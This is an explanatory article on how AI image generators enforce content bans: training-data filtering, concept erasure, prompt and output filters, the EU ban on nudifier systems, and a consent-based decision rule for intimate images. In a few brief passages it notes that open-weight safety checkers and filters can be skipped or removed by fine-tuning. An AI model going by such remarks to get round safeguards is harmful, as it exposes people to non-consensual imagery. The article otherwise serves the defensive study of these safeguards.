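# Content policies for AI image generators: defining prohibited categories and enforcing them through training

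## How an image generator works and where a rule can be enforced

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most current generators can also edit an uploaded picture. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Companies that release these models write content policies that define what the models must not produce, such as sexual images of children, nude pictures of real people who did not consent, and extremist propaganda.

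An image generator consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program has adjusted until the pictures come out right. No single weight is a rule, and writing a rule down doesn't change the weights. To enforce a prohibition, a developer can change what the model is trained on, adjust the weights after training, intervene while a picture is forming, or check what goes into and comes out of the model. How well each method works depends on how the picture is made and whose computer the model runs on.

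### From noise to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the method that later systems build on. The training program mixes random noise into a picture and has a neural network predict the noise from the mixture. The amount of noise increases with a step number that runs from 1 to 1,000. At step 1 the picture is almost intact, and by step 1,000 it contributes less than 1% of the mixture's strength.

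Their network handled pictures without captions. To make it follow a description, the developer gives it the description as one more input, which is the only change to the model that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, needed. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\lVert\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t,\;c\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

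Here $x_0$ is a training picture and $c$ is its caption in numerical form. The step number $t$ and the noise $\epsilon$ are random. The number $\bar\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture survives at step $t$, so the sum inside the brackets is the noisy mixture. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts the noise. The squared double bars measure how far the prediction is from the true noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the random draws. Ho and colleagues derived a longer version with a different weight for each step, and found that dropping these per-step weights gave better pictures. On a standard set of small images, a common error score (FID, where lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

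Nothing in this formula refers to a content policy. A low loss means the model predicts accurately on the pictures and captions the developer supplied. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces models' ability to draw pornography and violence to their training data, because developers use enormous collections of web images, such as LAION, that contain both.

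To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the program subtracts part of it, then adds a little fresh noise except at the last step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Later methods need far fewer, and Xie and colleagues ran their tests with 50.

A practical text-to-image system needs two more parts, the first of which is compression. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran the noise removal on a compact numerical version of the picture and expanded the result to full size at the end, which sharply reduced the computation needed. This design, called latent diffusion, is used in Stable Diffusion. By May 2025 it was "the de facto standard approach" for image and video models, according to Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025).

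The other part is the text encoder, a separate network that turns the words of the prompt into the numbers $c$ above. Those numbers enter the noise-removing network through layers of cross-attention, in which each region of the forming picture draws on the words most relevant to it. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually take the encoder ready-made and leave it unchanged while they train the rest. The encoder may therefore represent the words for a prohibited thing well even if the image network has never seen a picture of it.

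A network with only these parts tends to follow the prompt rather loosely, and guidance is the usual remedy. During training the developer blanks out the caption at random for some of the pictures, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a caption. When drawing, the program runs the network both ways at every step and combines the results. In the form that Ho and Salimans gave it,

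$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\varnothing$ is the blank caption, $w$ is the guidance strength and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the noise estimate the program actually uses. With $w=0$ this is the plain prediction from the caption. With $w=2$ the program moves three times as far from the captionless prediction as the caption alone would take it. (Some accounts, among them *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), use a scale $s=1+w$ for the same rule.) The price is variety. Stronger guidance gives pictures that match the prompt more closely and resemble one another more, a trade-off that a recent textbook account, *Generative Models* (2026), also describes.

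### Generators built on a language model

In a plain diffusion system, only the text encoder processes language. Newer products use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to handle the request. Sometimes that model generates the image itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced an image generator that is part of the language model GPT-4o. The addendum contrasts it with the company's earlier DALL·E series, which used diffusion. The new generator is autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. In other products, the language model interprets the user's request and then passes instructions to an image model, which it uses as a tool.

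Some systems also reason before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web, plan, and produce several images from a single prompt. Developers can enforce a rule at this reasoning step, which older systems lacked, by training the language model to respond to a prohibited request with a permitted picture. OpenAI did this, and on prompts written to elicit violations, 6.7% of images in thinking mode violated the policy before any output filter was applied, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode.

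But the same products also take photographs as input and edit them realistically, so a system can no longer judge a request by its words alone.

### The path of one request

If a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without clothes, the result would be non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a sexual or nude image of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. A rule against NCII can be enforced at seven points, two of them long before the user makes the request.

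Data filtering changes what a model can learn from by removing images of a given kind before training. For Imagen 4, Google reports removing unsafe and violent images and filtering captions to reduce unsafe text and personal information. OpenAI reports in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that it uses classifiers on its training data to prevent or reduce explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. A developer who finds a gap after training may have to retrain the model, which Xie and colleagues say would take more than 150,000 hours on A100 chips for Stable Diffusion. Even then, the model may still be able to produce some problem images.

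Post-training, which is any training after the main run, changes the model's weights and so what it tends to draw. Concept erasure is a type of post-training that aims to stop a generator from drawing a chosen thing. Na and colleagues describe a method, ESD, that trains the network until its prediction for the unwanted concept matches its prediction for a blank caption. This should work because, in the guidance formula, equal predictions have a difference of zero, which no value of $w$ can amplify. In practice the match is never exact, and it holds only for the wordings that training covered.

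When a request arrives, a separate prompt filter checks the text and any uploaded image, and determines whether the request reaches the generator. For the colleague's photograph, the filter has to consider both together, because the picture is innocent on its own and the words might be innocent with a different picture. OpenAI runs this kind of combined analysis for edits. Its system has two stages, a policy check before the request goes to the image model and a second model that examines all incoming text and images.

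If the request passes, a developer can still enforce a rule at the text encoder by changing the numbers that represent the prompt. Xie and colleagues tested two versions of this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first finds the words that contribute most to a classifier's "unsafe" score and shifts their numbers until the score drops. The second attaches a learned sequence to prompts that the classifier flags. On 4,703 prompts from a public test collection, a nudity detector found 659 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 43 with the first version and 38 with the second. These counts include armpits and feet, so they overstate actual nudity, but detections of exposed female breasts also fell, from 289 to 19 with the first version and 9 with the second.

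Steering during generation changes the course of the noise removal while the picture is still forming. The simplest kind reuses guidance: the method SLD has the network make an additional prediction for a text that describes unsafe content, and uses it to move the picture away from that content. Steering by a safety classifier is harder, because ordinary classifiers work on clean pictures and the picture halfway through is mostly noise. Na and colleagues get around this by estimating the finished picture from the noisy one at a given step. They score the estimate with a safety function $g$ and nudge the encoded prompt in the direction that raises the score:

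$$c \leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat x_0)$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the estimated finished picture, $\nabla_c$ gives the direction in which changing $c$ raises the score fastest, and $\rho$ sets the size of the nudge. The model's weights stay as they were. That makes the method cheap to adapt to a different idea of what is safe, which Na and colleagues count in its favour, since standards differ between people and cultures. Its protection can be no better than the safety function, however. A detector that looks for nudity has no way of knowing whether the person in the picture agreed to it.

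An output filter controls which finished images reach the user. It can catch violations that every earlier safeguard missed, including those nobody could have predicted from the prompt, but only after the system has used the computing power to generate the image. In OpenAI's system, the model that checks the inputs also checks the outputs.

An operator can enforce a rule at the account level by stopping a user from making more requests. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated review of past conversations with human review, and it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. An operator would learn much more about a user from forty attempts involving the same colleague's photograph than from a single blocked image.

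### Hosted and open-weight models

The operator of a hosted model, which users can reach only through the operator's service, can enforce rules at all seven points. The filters run on the operator's computers, where users can't access them. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its user becomes the operator. A downloader can leave out the filters, which are separate programs, but still receives the weights as the developer trained them.

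| Enforcement point | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Holds, until someone trains the model on new images of the removed kind |
| Post-training | Holds, until someone trains the weights further |
| Prompt filter | Optional |
| Text encoder | A changed encoder comes with the download, but the user can replace it |
| Steering during generation | Optional |
| Output filter | Optional |
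| Account enforcement | Absent, since there are no accounts |

The first two rows are where a developer can enforce a training-time prohibition, a rule that changes what the model learns and so holds even with no filter running. For an open-weight model, this is almost the only kind of rule that has any effect. It isn't permanent, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), and the developer can't recall copies.

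Xie and colleagues argue instead that the key is to clean up the prompts, since a generator needs a great deal of data and even harmful images can improve the quality of its pictures. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because the operator controls every prompt the model receives. It works poorly for the open-weight model they tested, because users can skip the cleaning step. Training-time prohibitions have some use in hosted models too, if only because every filter misses some cases and a model that seldom draws prohibited images leaves fewer to catch.

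### From one checker to several layers

Two versions of Stable Diffusion enforced content rules at different stages. The first, released to the public in August 2022, came with a safety checker, an output filter that examined each finished picture. The checker was open-source code running on the user's own machine, and Xie and colleagues describe filters of this type as easy to circumvent. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, the developers filtered unsafe images out of the training data.

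Hosted services added layers of enforcement instead. OpenAI has used text and image classifiers since it launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025. Google's model card for Imagen 4, from two months later, lists safety filtering before training and possible filtering of outputs in production. By April 2026, with ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI had a classifier that ran before the image model, a reasoning model that checked inputs and outputs, a thinking mode trained to turn violating requests into safe ones, and account suspensions for some repeated misuse. For Images 2.5, later that year, OpenAI described the first check as a language model that assesses each request against the policy.

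## Writing a prohibited category so that it can be enforced

Developers turn a policy into training material by having labellers mark pictures as violating or permitted. Those labels determine which pictures developers remove from the training data, what the filters learn to catch, and how the finished model scores in tests. When labellers interpret a rule differently, they label the same picture differently, and that inconsistency carries over to the filters and the model.

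A developer can check for this before training anything, by giving two labellers the same pictures and computing Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged pictures at random, at their usual rate. Suppose each labeller flags 5 of 100 pictures, with only 2 in common. They agree on 94 pictures (the 2 that both flag and the 92 that neither does), but $p_e$ is $0.05^2+0.95^2=0.905$, so kappa is only 0.37. Because violations are rare in most collections, labellers can agree on most pictures even when they interpret the rule differently.

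### What a rule has to settle

The definition matters most to whether a category can be enforced. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans sexually explicit content and gives as its example content made "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". A labeller can't see that purpose and has to guess it. European law, described below, instead lists body parts, which a labeller can look for. But a picture can be plainly sexual with none of those parts exposed, and a photograph of a birth may show several.

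A rule also needs to specify what evidence labellers should consider. A labeller might see only the finished picture, or also the prompt, the uploaded photograph and the user's earlier requests. Two labellers who understand a rule in the same way will still disagree if only one of them knows that a nude image was made from a clothed photograph of the user's colleague.

Most mistakes involve permitted pictures that closely resemble banned ones. For nudity, these include anatomy, breastfeeding and much of art history. Naming them in the rule helps labellers more than lengthening the definition would. Drawings and invented characters need a separate decision, because the reasons for a ban may or may not apply to them. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", whereas a ban on intimate pictures made without consent protects nobody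 when the person shown doesn't exist.

Some pictures will stay doubtful, and the rule should give a default for them. Let $p$ be the probability that a picture violates the policy, $c_m$ the cost of letting a violation through and $c_b$ the cost of blocking a permitted picture. Blocking costs $(1-p)c_b$ on average and allowing costs $p\,c_m$, so blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$p>\frac{c_b}{c_b+c_m}$$

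A developer who considers a missed violation nine times as bad as a wrongful block should block when the probability of a violation is 10% or higher. For sexual images of children, a missed violation is so much worse than a wrongful block that almost any real doubt is enough reason to block.

### What developers publish

Few public policies settle all this. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, cover all the company's products rather than images in particular. They forbid non-consensual intimate content, sexual violence and "terrorism or violence". They also forbid child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether or not AI generated any part of it, and sexualising anyone under 18. They contain no general ban on sexual images of adults, though the company's products can be stricter.

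Most of these clauses describe what a user does. A labeller looking at a picture of a medieval battle can't apply a ban on using a service for violence, because the picture doesn't show what the user wants it for. OpenAI's rule on likeness has the same problem. Users may not use a person's photorealistic image without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", but whether a picture confuses anyone depends on its caption and where it appears. OpenAI presumably gives its classifiers something more detailed than these clauses.

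Google's prohibited use policy addresses users and bans, among other things, content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery or violent extremism. Its Gemini guidelines address the model's output and are closer to something a labeller could use, because they name excessive blood, gore and injuries, explicit sexual acts, and sexual body parts shown "in an explicit manner". They don't define how much blood is excessive. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and its use policy adds cases where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. As written, that clause applies to the whole policy rather than to particular categories. OpenAI instead grants exceptions case by case to approved partners, so an ordinary user can't claim one by being an artist.

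People whose use falls near the edge of such a rule may struggle to find out in advance whether it is allowed. In *Content policy clarification*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Julie asked whether a paid service could turn photographs of children into stylised, non-sexual illustrations with the parents' consent. She wanted documented confirmation before scaling up, but was told that Google does not issue documented approvals for individual uses.

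Developers of open-weight models write their rules into a licence. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, released with the first Stable Diffusion in 2022, forbids unlawful use, exploiting or harming minors, and harassing or defaming people. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. The licence has no clause on nudity, sexual content or bloodshed as such, so it bans harmful conduct but leaves the content of pictures almost unregulated. Later releases carry other terms. Nobody sees the pictures people generate on their own computers, so no one could have applied a more detailed definition.

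Researchers who build image classifiers have the opposite need. LlavaGuard, a family of open models that Helff and colleagues published in 2024, sorts pictures into nine categories:

- hate, humiliation and harassment
- violence, harm or cruelty
- sexual content
- nudity
- criminal planning
- weapons or substance abuse
- self-harm
- animal cruelty
- disasters or emergencies

The operator gives LlavaGuard a picture and a written policy. For each category, the policy lists what a picture should not contain and what it may contain, so the rule itself covers permitted content that resembles prohibited content. LlavaGuard returns a verdict, a category and a reason. Treating nudity separately from sexual content lets an operator allow a life drawing and still block pornography.

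| | OpenAI | Google | Stable Diffusion licence, 2022 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images without consent | Banned | Banned | Only if unlawful or harassing | No separate category |
| Sexual images of adults | No general ban | Banned if explicit | No clause | Two categories, sexual content and nudity |
| Sexual images of children | Banned, including AI-generated | Banned | Banned as exploitation of minors | No separate category |
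| Violence | Bans using the service for it | Bans gratuitous depictions | No clause on depictions | Own category |
| Exceptions | Approved partners | Education, documentary, science, art, public benefit | None for particular purposes | Operator edits the policy text |

LlavaGuard's gaps are in the rows where the companies are firmest. Its categories describe what is in a picture, and consent isn't.

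Policies also change. OpenAI lists 14 revisions of its usage rules since February 2021. A company can replace the policy text in a prompt filter in an afternoon, but a model's weights still reflect the policy in force when people labelled its training images.

### The legal minimum

A company's policy must ban at least what the law bans. For intimate images, the most detailed legal text is now the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of AI practices that the Union bans outright. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026. Four months earlier, X's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* by Heinz and Batista Cabanas. Both points have applied since 2 December 2026.

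Point (ba) covers adults as well as children. It concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must be to that generation or manipulation, so having posed nude for a photographer doesn't count as consent to images a generator makes later.

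The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, define these terms precisely enough for a labeller to apply. Intimate parts include the genitals, pubic area and anus, as well as exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body. A credible body counts even if the setting is absurd or the body looks nothing like the person's real one, so it is no defence that the generated body was only a guess. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies are not covered, nor are edits to an existing intimate picture that expose nothing more, such as a new background or better contrast.

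Point (bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, and borrows its definition from a 2011 directive. The ban applies regardless of consent, and the child need not exist. Alexandersson (2026) notes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that it extends to fictional characters. The exception is a "without right" defence under national law. This can cover certain criminal investigations and authorised testing, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an association of hotlines that receive reports of such material. INHOPE adds that a revised directive has had provisional political agreement since June and awaits formal adoption. The definition used in point (bb) may therefore change.

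Under either point, a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the law only in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to produce the prohibited material. The second is when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse. The second test applies to general-purpose image generators.

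Deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system under their own authority, violate the ban only if they use a system to produce prohibited content on purpose. Generating a nude by accident doesn't violate it, and neither does lawful use of a poorly protected system. Alexandersson reads the ban as also covering private individuals, but this is doubtful because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and the amendment didn't change that definition. National criminal law may still apply to private individuals.

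The safeguards in the European Union's recitals closely match the points where an image generator can enforce a policy. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts, controlling outputs and detecting abuse. Measures are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance through a web interface, could also follow up on misuse and report it.

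Open-weight developers are in a less certain position. Alexandersson points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to Article 5. Someone who adapts a general model and offers a finished undressing tool can fall under the ban, but Alexandersson finds it far from obvious that distributing the weights alone does too. Under the recitals, regulators should consider how a provider released its system, including whether the release was open source, when they judge what corrective action is reasonable.

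Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. For most companies the cap is whichever is higher, so the percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The ban already binds providers, but the Commission's guidelines on how to interpret it are still a draft, published the day the ban began to apply and open for comment until 8 January 2027. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began to apply.

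According to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours. The American requirement comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025. EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove these images. A removal deadline starts only after someone has published an image, so it gives developers little help in deciding what an image generator should refuse to make.

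### How much protection is enough

The main complaint about the European text is that a provider can't tell when it has complied. "This is not a strict prohibition," Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*. In her account, the prohibition depends on a system's intended purpose and how people use it. Lithuania's regulator told Soares in June that the practical arrangements for enforcement were not yet fully defined. The regulation's key terms, "reasonable", "adequate" and "sufficiently reduce", are all matters of degree. It sets no numerical threshold for judging measured violation rates, such as the ones OpenAI reported for ChatGPT Images 2.0.

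Supporters answer that the listed measures are concrete and that the industry already uses them. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Soares that the cost would be minimal because most providers don't want these images and already have protections. Before legislators had settled the text, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) defended a similar standard on different grounds in *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch. They argued that nobody can guarantee a safeguard against every circumvention, so a law that punished each failure would in effect punish image generation itself, including open-source development. They wanted liability to fall on providers without adequate safeguards and on anyone who removes the safeguards from somebody else's model.

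That case for a flexible standard is persuasive. A fixed percentage would also mean little, since the share of unsafe pictures depends on the prompts a tester chooses. But Gregorová's reply settles which measures a provider should have, not how well they must work, so a provider can adopt every measure on the list and still let unsafe pictures through. Until the guidelines are final or a court rules, the practical benchmark is whatever comparable companies achieve. That favours large hosted services, which can measure how often their own safeguards fail.

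Critics also dispute the category. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, told Soares that what counts as "intimate" varies between cultures and individuals, and that requiring an identifiable victim makes protection harder to get. Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, gave the example of generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs. Some women would experience these as a serious violation, even though they expose no body part on the European list. Labellers agree more often because the list leaves such cases out. A company could add a rule against removing religious dress from photographs of real people, which labellers could apply quite reliably by comparing the upload with the result.

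### One ban turned into a decision rule

"No intimate images of identifiable people without their consent" is an aim, and the European definitions supply most of the detail needed to turn it into a rule. The version below adds a default for cases where evidence is missing. The labeller sees the finished picture, the prompt, and any uploaded photograph or consent record, and follows the steps in order.

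1. If anyone in a nude or sexual picture appears to be under 18, or the request makes them so, stop. The separate rule on children decides, and consent is irrelevant to it.
2. Does the picture show a listed body part or sexually explicit activity? If it doesn't, allow it. For an edit of a picture that was already intimate, ask whether the edit exposes more or changes the sexual activity, and allow it if it does neither.
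3. Could the face or body pass for that of a living person in a photograph? If not, allow the picture.
4. Can anyone tell who the person is? An uploaded photograph of a real person counts as a yes, and so does a name in the prompt, a recognisable face or a distinctive tattoo. If there is no such sign, allow the picture.
5. Does the operator hold a record of that person's explicit consent to this particular generation? If it does, allow the picture. If the record is missing or unclear, block it.

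"Allow" here means only that this rule raises no objection. For adults the steps reduce to a short formula,

$$V = N\land R\land I\land \lnot C$$

in which a picture is a violation ($V$) if it is intimate ($N$), realistic ($R$) and of an identifiable person ($I$), and there is no recorded consent ($\lnot C$). All four conditions must hold, so a single clear "no" to $N$, $R$ or $I$ ends the inquiry.

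| Case | Intimate | Realistic | Identifiable | Consent on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical illustration of a generic body | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Allow |
| Invented figure in the style of a classical nude | Yes | No | No | Not needed | Allow |
| Swimwear advertisement with a known model | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Allow |
| Photograph of a named person, edited to undress them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Block |
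| Photorealistic nude of a fictional adult | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Allow |
| Performer who agreed to this picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |

Small changes to the facts would change the outcome in several of these cases. If the medical illustration starts from a patient's photograph, the answer at step 4 becomes yes and the clinic needs the patient's consent. The European Union's recitals allow an exception when the patient can't consent, for example in an emergency, and medical professionals need the picture for diagnosis or treatment. A company that serves hospitals would have to write that exception into its policy.

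The classical nude is harder to judge when the user asks for a living politician's face. The test is whether the person's face or body is credible, however unreal the scene around it, so a painted style isn't enough to make the image acceptable. A loose sketch is allowed, but a meticulous oil portrait on a plausible body probably isn't. I expect two labellers to disagree most at this step, and agreed example pictures would help them more than further wording.

 

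Step 2 excludes the swimwear advertisement from the prohibited category, unless the swimsuit exposes the buttocks, which are on the list. The woman pictured may still object to the use of her face, but that objection belongs under a rule on likeness, such as OpenAI's.

The term "fictional adult" is risky because it can cover characters who look like real people. A film character has an actor's face, so a photorealistic picture of the character also shows an identifiable person. An invented face may also resemble someone by accident, and labellers can't be expected to notice. Google's policy would prohibit the picture anyway if it were sexually explicit, whoever was in it.

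The edited photograph and the performer's picture are the most important pair for training. They can be identical in every pixel and differ only in a record on the operator's computer.

### What the picture doesn't show

Nudity is a visible category, meaning that a labeller can decide most cases by looking at the image. Blood, weapons and extremist symbols are mostly visible too, although a museum catalogue and a recruitment poster may use the same symbol. Consent is a contextual category because a labeller can't determine it from the picture alone. Identity falls in between, since a labeller may recognise a film star but not a private person whose colleagues would recognise her. Sometimes the material around an image identifies the person. Shultz and colleagues found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudifier next to the politician's biography,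 social media accounts or official portrait.

This sets a limit that better training can't remove. Take all the requests for realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people, and let $q$ be the share in which the person has consented. If nothing in the picture or the prompt distinguishes those requests from the rest, a system that sees only these has to treat them all alike, apart from guessing. Its error rate on them is then at least

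$$\min(q,\,1-q)$$

When $q$ is 10%, a generator that never draws such pictures gets 10% of requests wrong, and one that always draws them gets 90% wrong. More examples don't help, because they don't contain the missing fact.

A developer who wants to enforce the ban in the weights therefore has to train on a substitute that is visible in the image, such as all realistic nudity. That blocks the edited photograph, but also the performer, the fictional adult and perhaps the medical illustration, none of which the original rule prohibits. Removing names from the training captions is a narrower substitute, and may stop a model from drawing celebrities on request. It does not protect a private person whose photograph the user uploads, because the model can edit the photograph without her name.

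People have to supply the missing facts. For systems meant to produce intimate material, the European Union's recitals call for means of distribution that allow the provider to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted to go further and require consent whenever an app makes or edits pictures of real people, except in art and satire. Semenzin told Soares that the person who makes or shares the image should have to prove consent, so that a victim doesn't have to prove its absence once the picture is circulating. Step 5 of the rule above follows her view by treating a missing record as a refusal.

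The person depicted can also report the picture afterwards. Google has a form for people whose likeness another user has generated or altered with its image and video tools without their explicit consent. Such a report gives the operator two facts the classifier lacked: who the person is and that she didn't consent. But it can come only after she has found the picture. The operator of a hosted model can act on the report, while the developer of a downloaded model can't. That developer also receives no consent records, so the only ban it can train into the weights is one based on what is visible in the picture.

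## Removing prohibited images from the training data

Filtering the training data is the earliest way a developer can enforce a ban on visible content. The approach is appealing because a model trained without images of naked bodies should have trouble generating them. For several years, developers had little more than their own impressions of how well this worked. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers measured the effect by training the same model on differently filtered data.

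### From a written rule to a smaller dataset

Developers score every image for each prohibited category, remove those that exceed the threshold set for that category, train a new model on the rest, and test what it generates.

Labelling material that is illegal to possess starts with lists of known files. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes, short fingerprints computed from images already confirmed as abuse, so matching against them can't find an image that nobody has reported. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or compressed copies.

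Everything else needs a classifier that gives each picture a score. In 2022 OpenAI described how it built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content before training DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It wrote a specification of each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and then used the unfinished classifier to choose which pictures people should label next. To reduce false alarms, labellers checked pictures that the classifier had flagged at a very low threshold, most of which were harmless. To find violations the classifier was missing, the team trained hundreds of versions on different portions of the labelled data, identified the violations they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures.

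OpenAI set the final filter thresholds to catch nearly every violation, even though this meant wrongly removing many images. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model more later, but making it forget is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images didn't violate the policy.

A high share of mistakes is normal when violations are rare. Let $p$ be the share of violating pictures in the data, $r$ the filter's recall (the share of violations it catches) and $f$ the share of permitted pictures it wrongly flags. After filtering, the share of violations is

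$$p'=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 1% of a million pictures violate the policy, and a filter removes 95% of the violations (its recall) and 4% of the permitted pictures (its false positive rate, $f$). It removes 9,500 violations and 39,600 permitted pictures, so about four in five removals are mistakes. The remaining 950,900 pictures include 500 violations, or about 0.05%.

### What the early filters removed by accident

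To measure the effect of its filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The second copy generally produced less explicit and less graphic content when prompted for it. But when asked for a chief executive, it drew almost only men, while the first copy drew mostly men. Filtering may have caused this by removing more images of women than of men, since it cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

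The remedy was to give the surviving pictures different weights. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied that picture's training loss by

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI gives the example of a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. Two thirds of the remaining pictures are cats, and counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance without putting back any of the removed pictures.

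Reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that reproduced the filter exactly would give every remaining image the same weight and correct nothing, so OpenAI used a simple model that responds to broad kinds of image. After reweighting, the frequencies of the words "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

Stability AI had a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* records that the developers filtered the data using a detector from LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, with an "unsafe" score threshold of 0.1. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. A few weeks later, for version 2.1, the company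 trained the model further on data filtered at a looser threshold of 0.98.

If the detector's scores were true probabilities, the first threshold would be right when a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, as in the previous section's example. A threshold of 0.98 would be right when a wrongful removal is 49 times as bad as a missed violation. Stability AI says the looser filter still removed adult content.

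OpenAI also loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery, and added narrower filters for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This recovered training data and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. Narrowing the categories is better than only moving a threshold, because it can keep permitted images that a broad filter would wrongly remove, whereas moving a threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

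### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion's developers drew their training data from LAION-5B, a public list of links to some 5.8 billion captioned images. In December, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included many hundreds of known child sexual abuse images. Thiel combined both kinds of hash matching with classifiers and a search for images similar to those already found. 404 Media reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, about one in every 1.8 million images, and that outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them.

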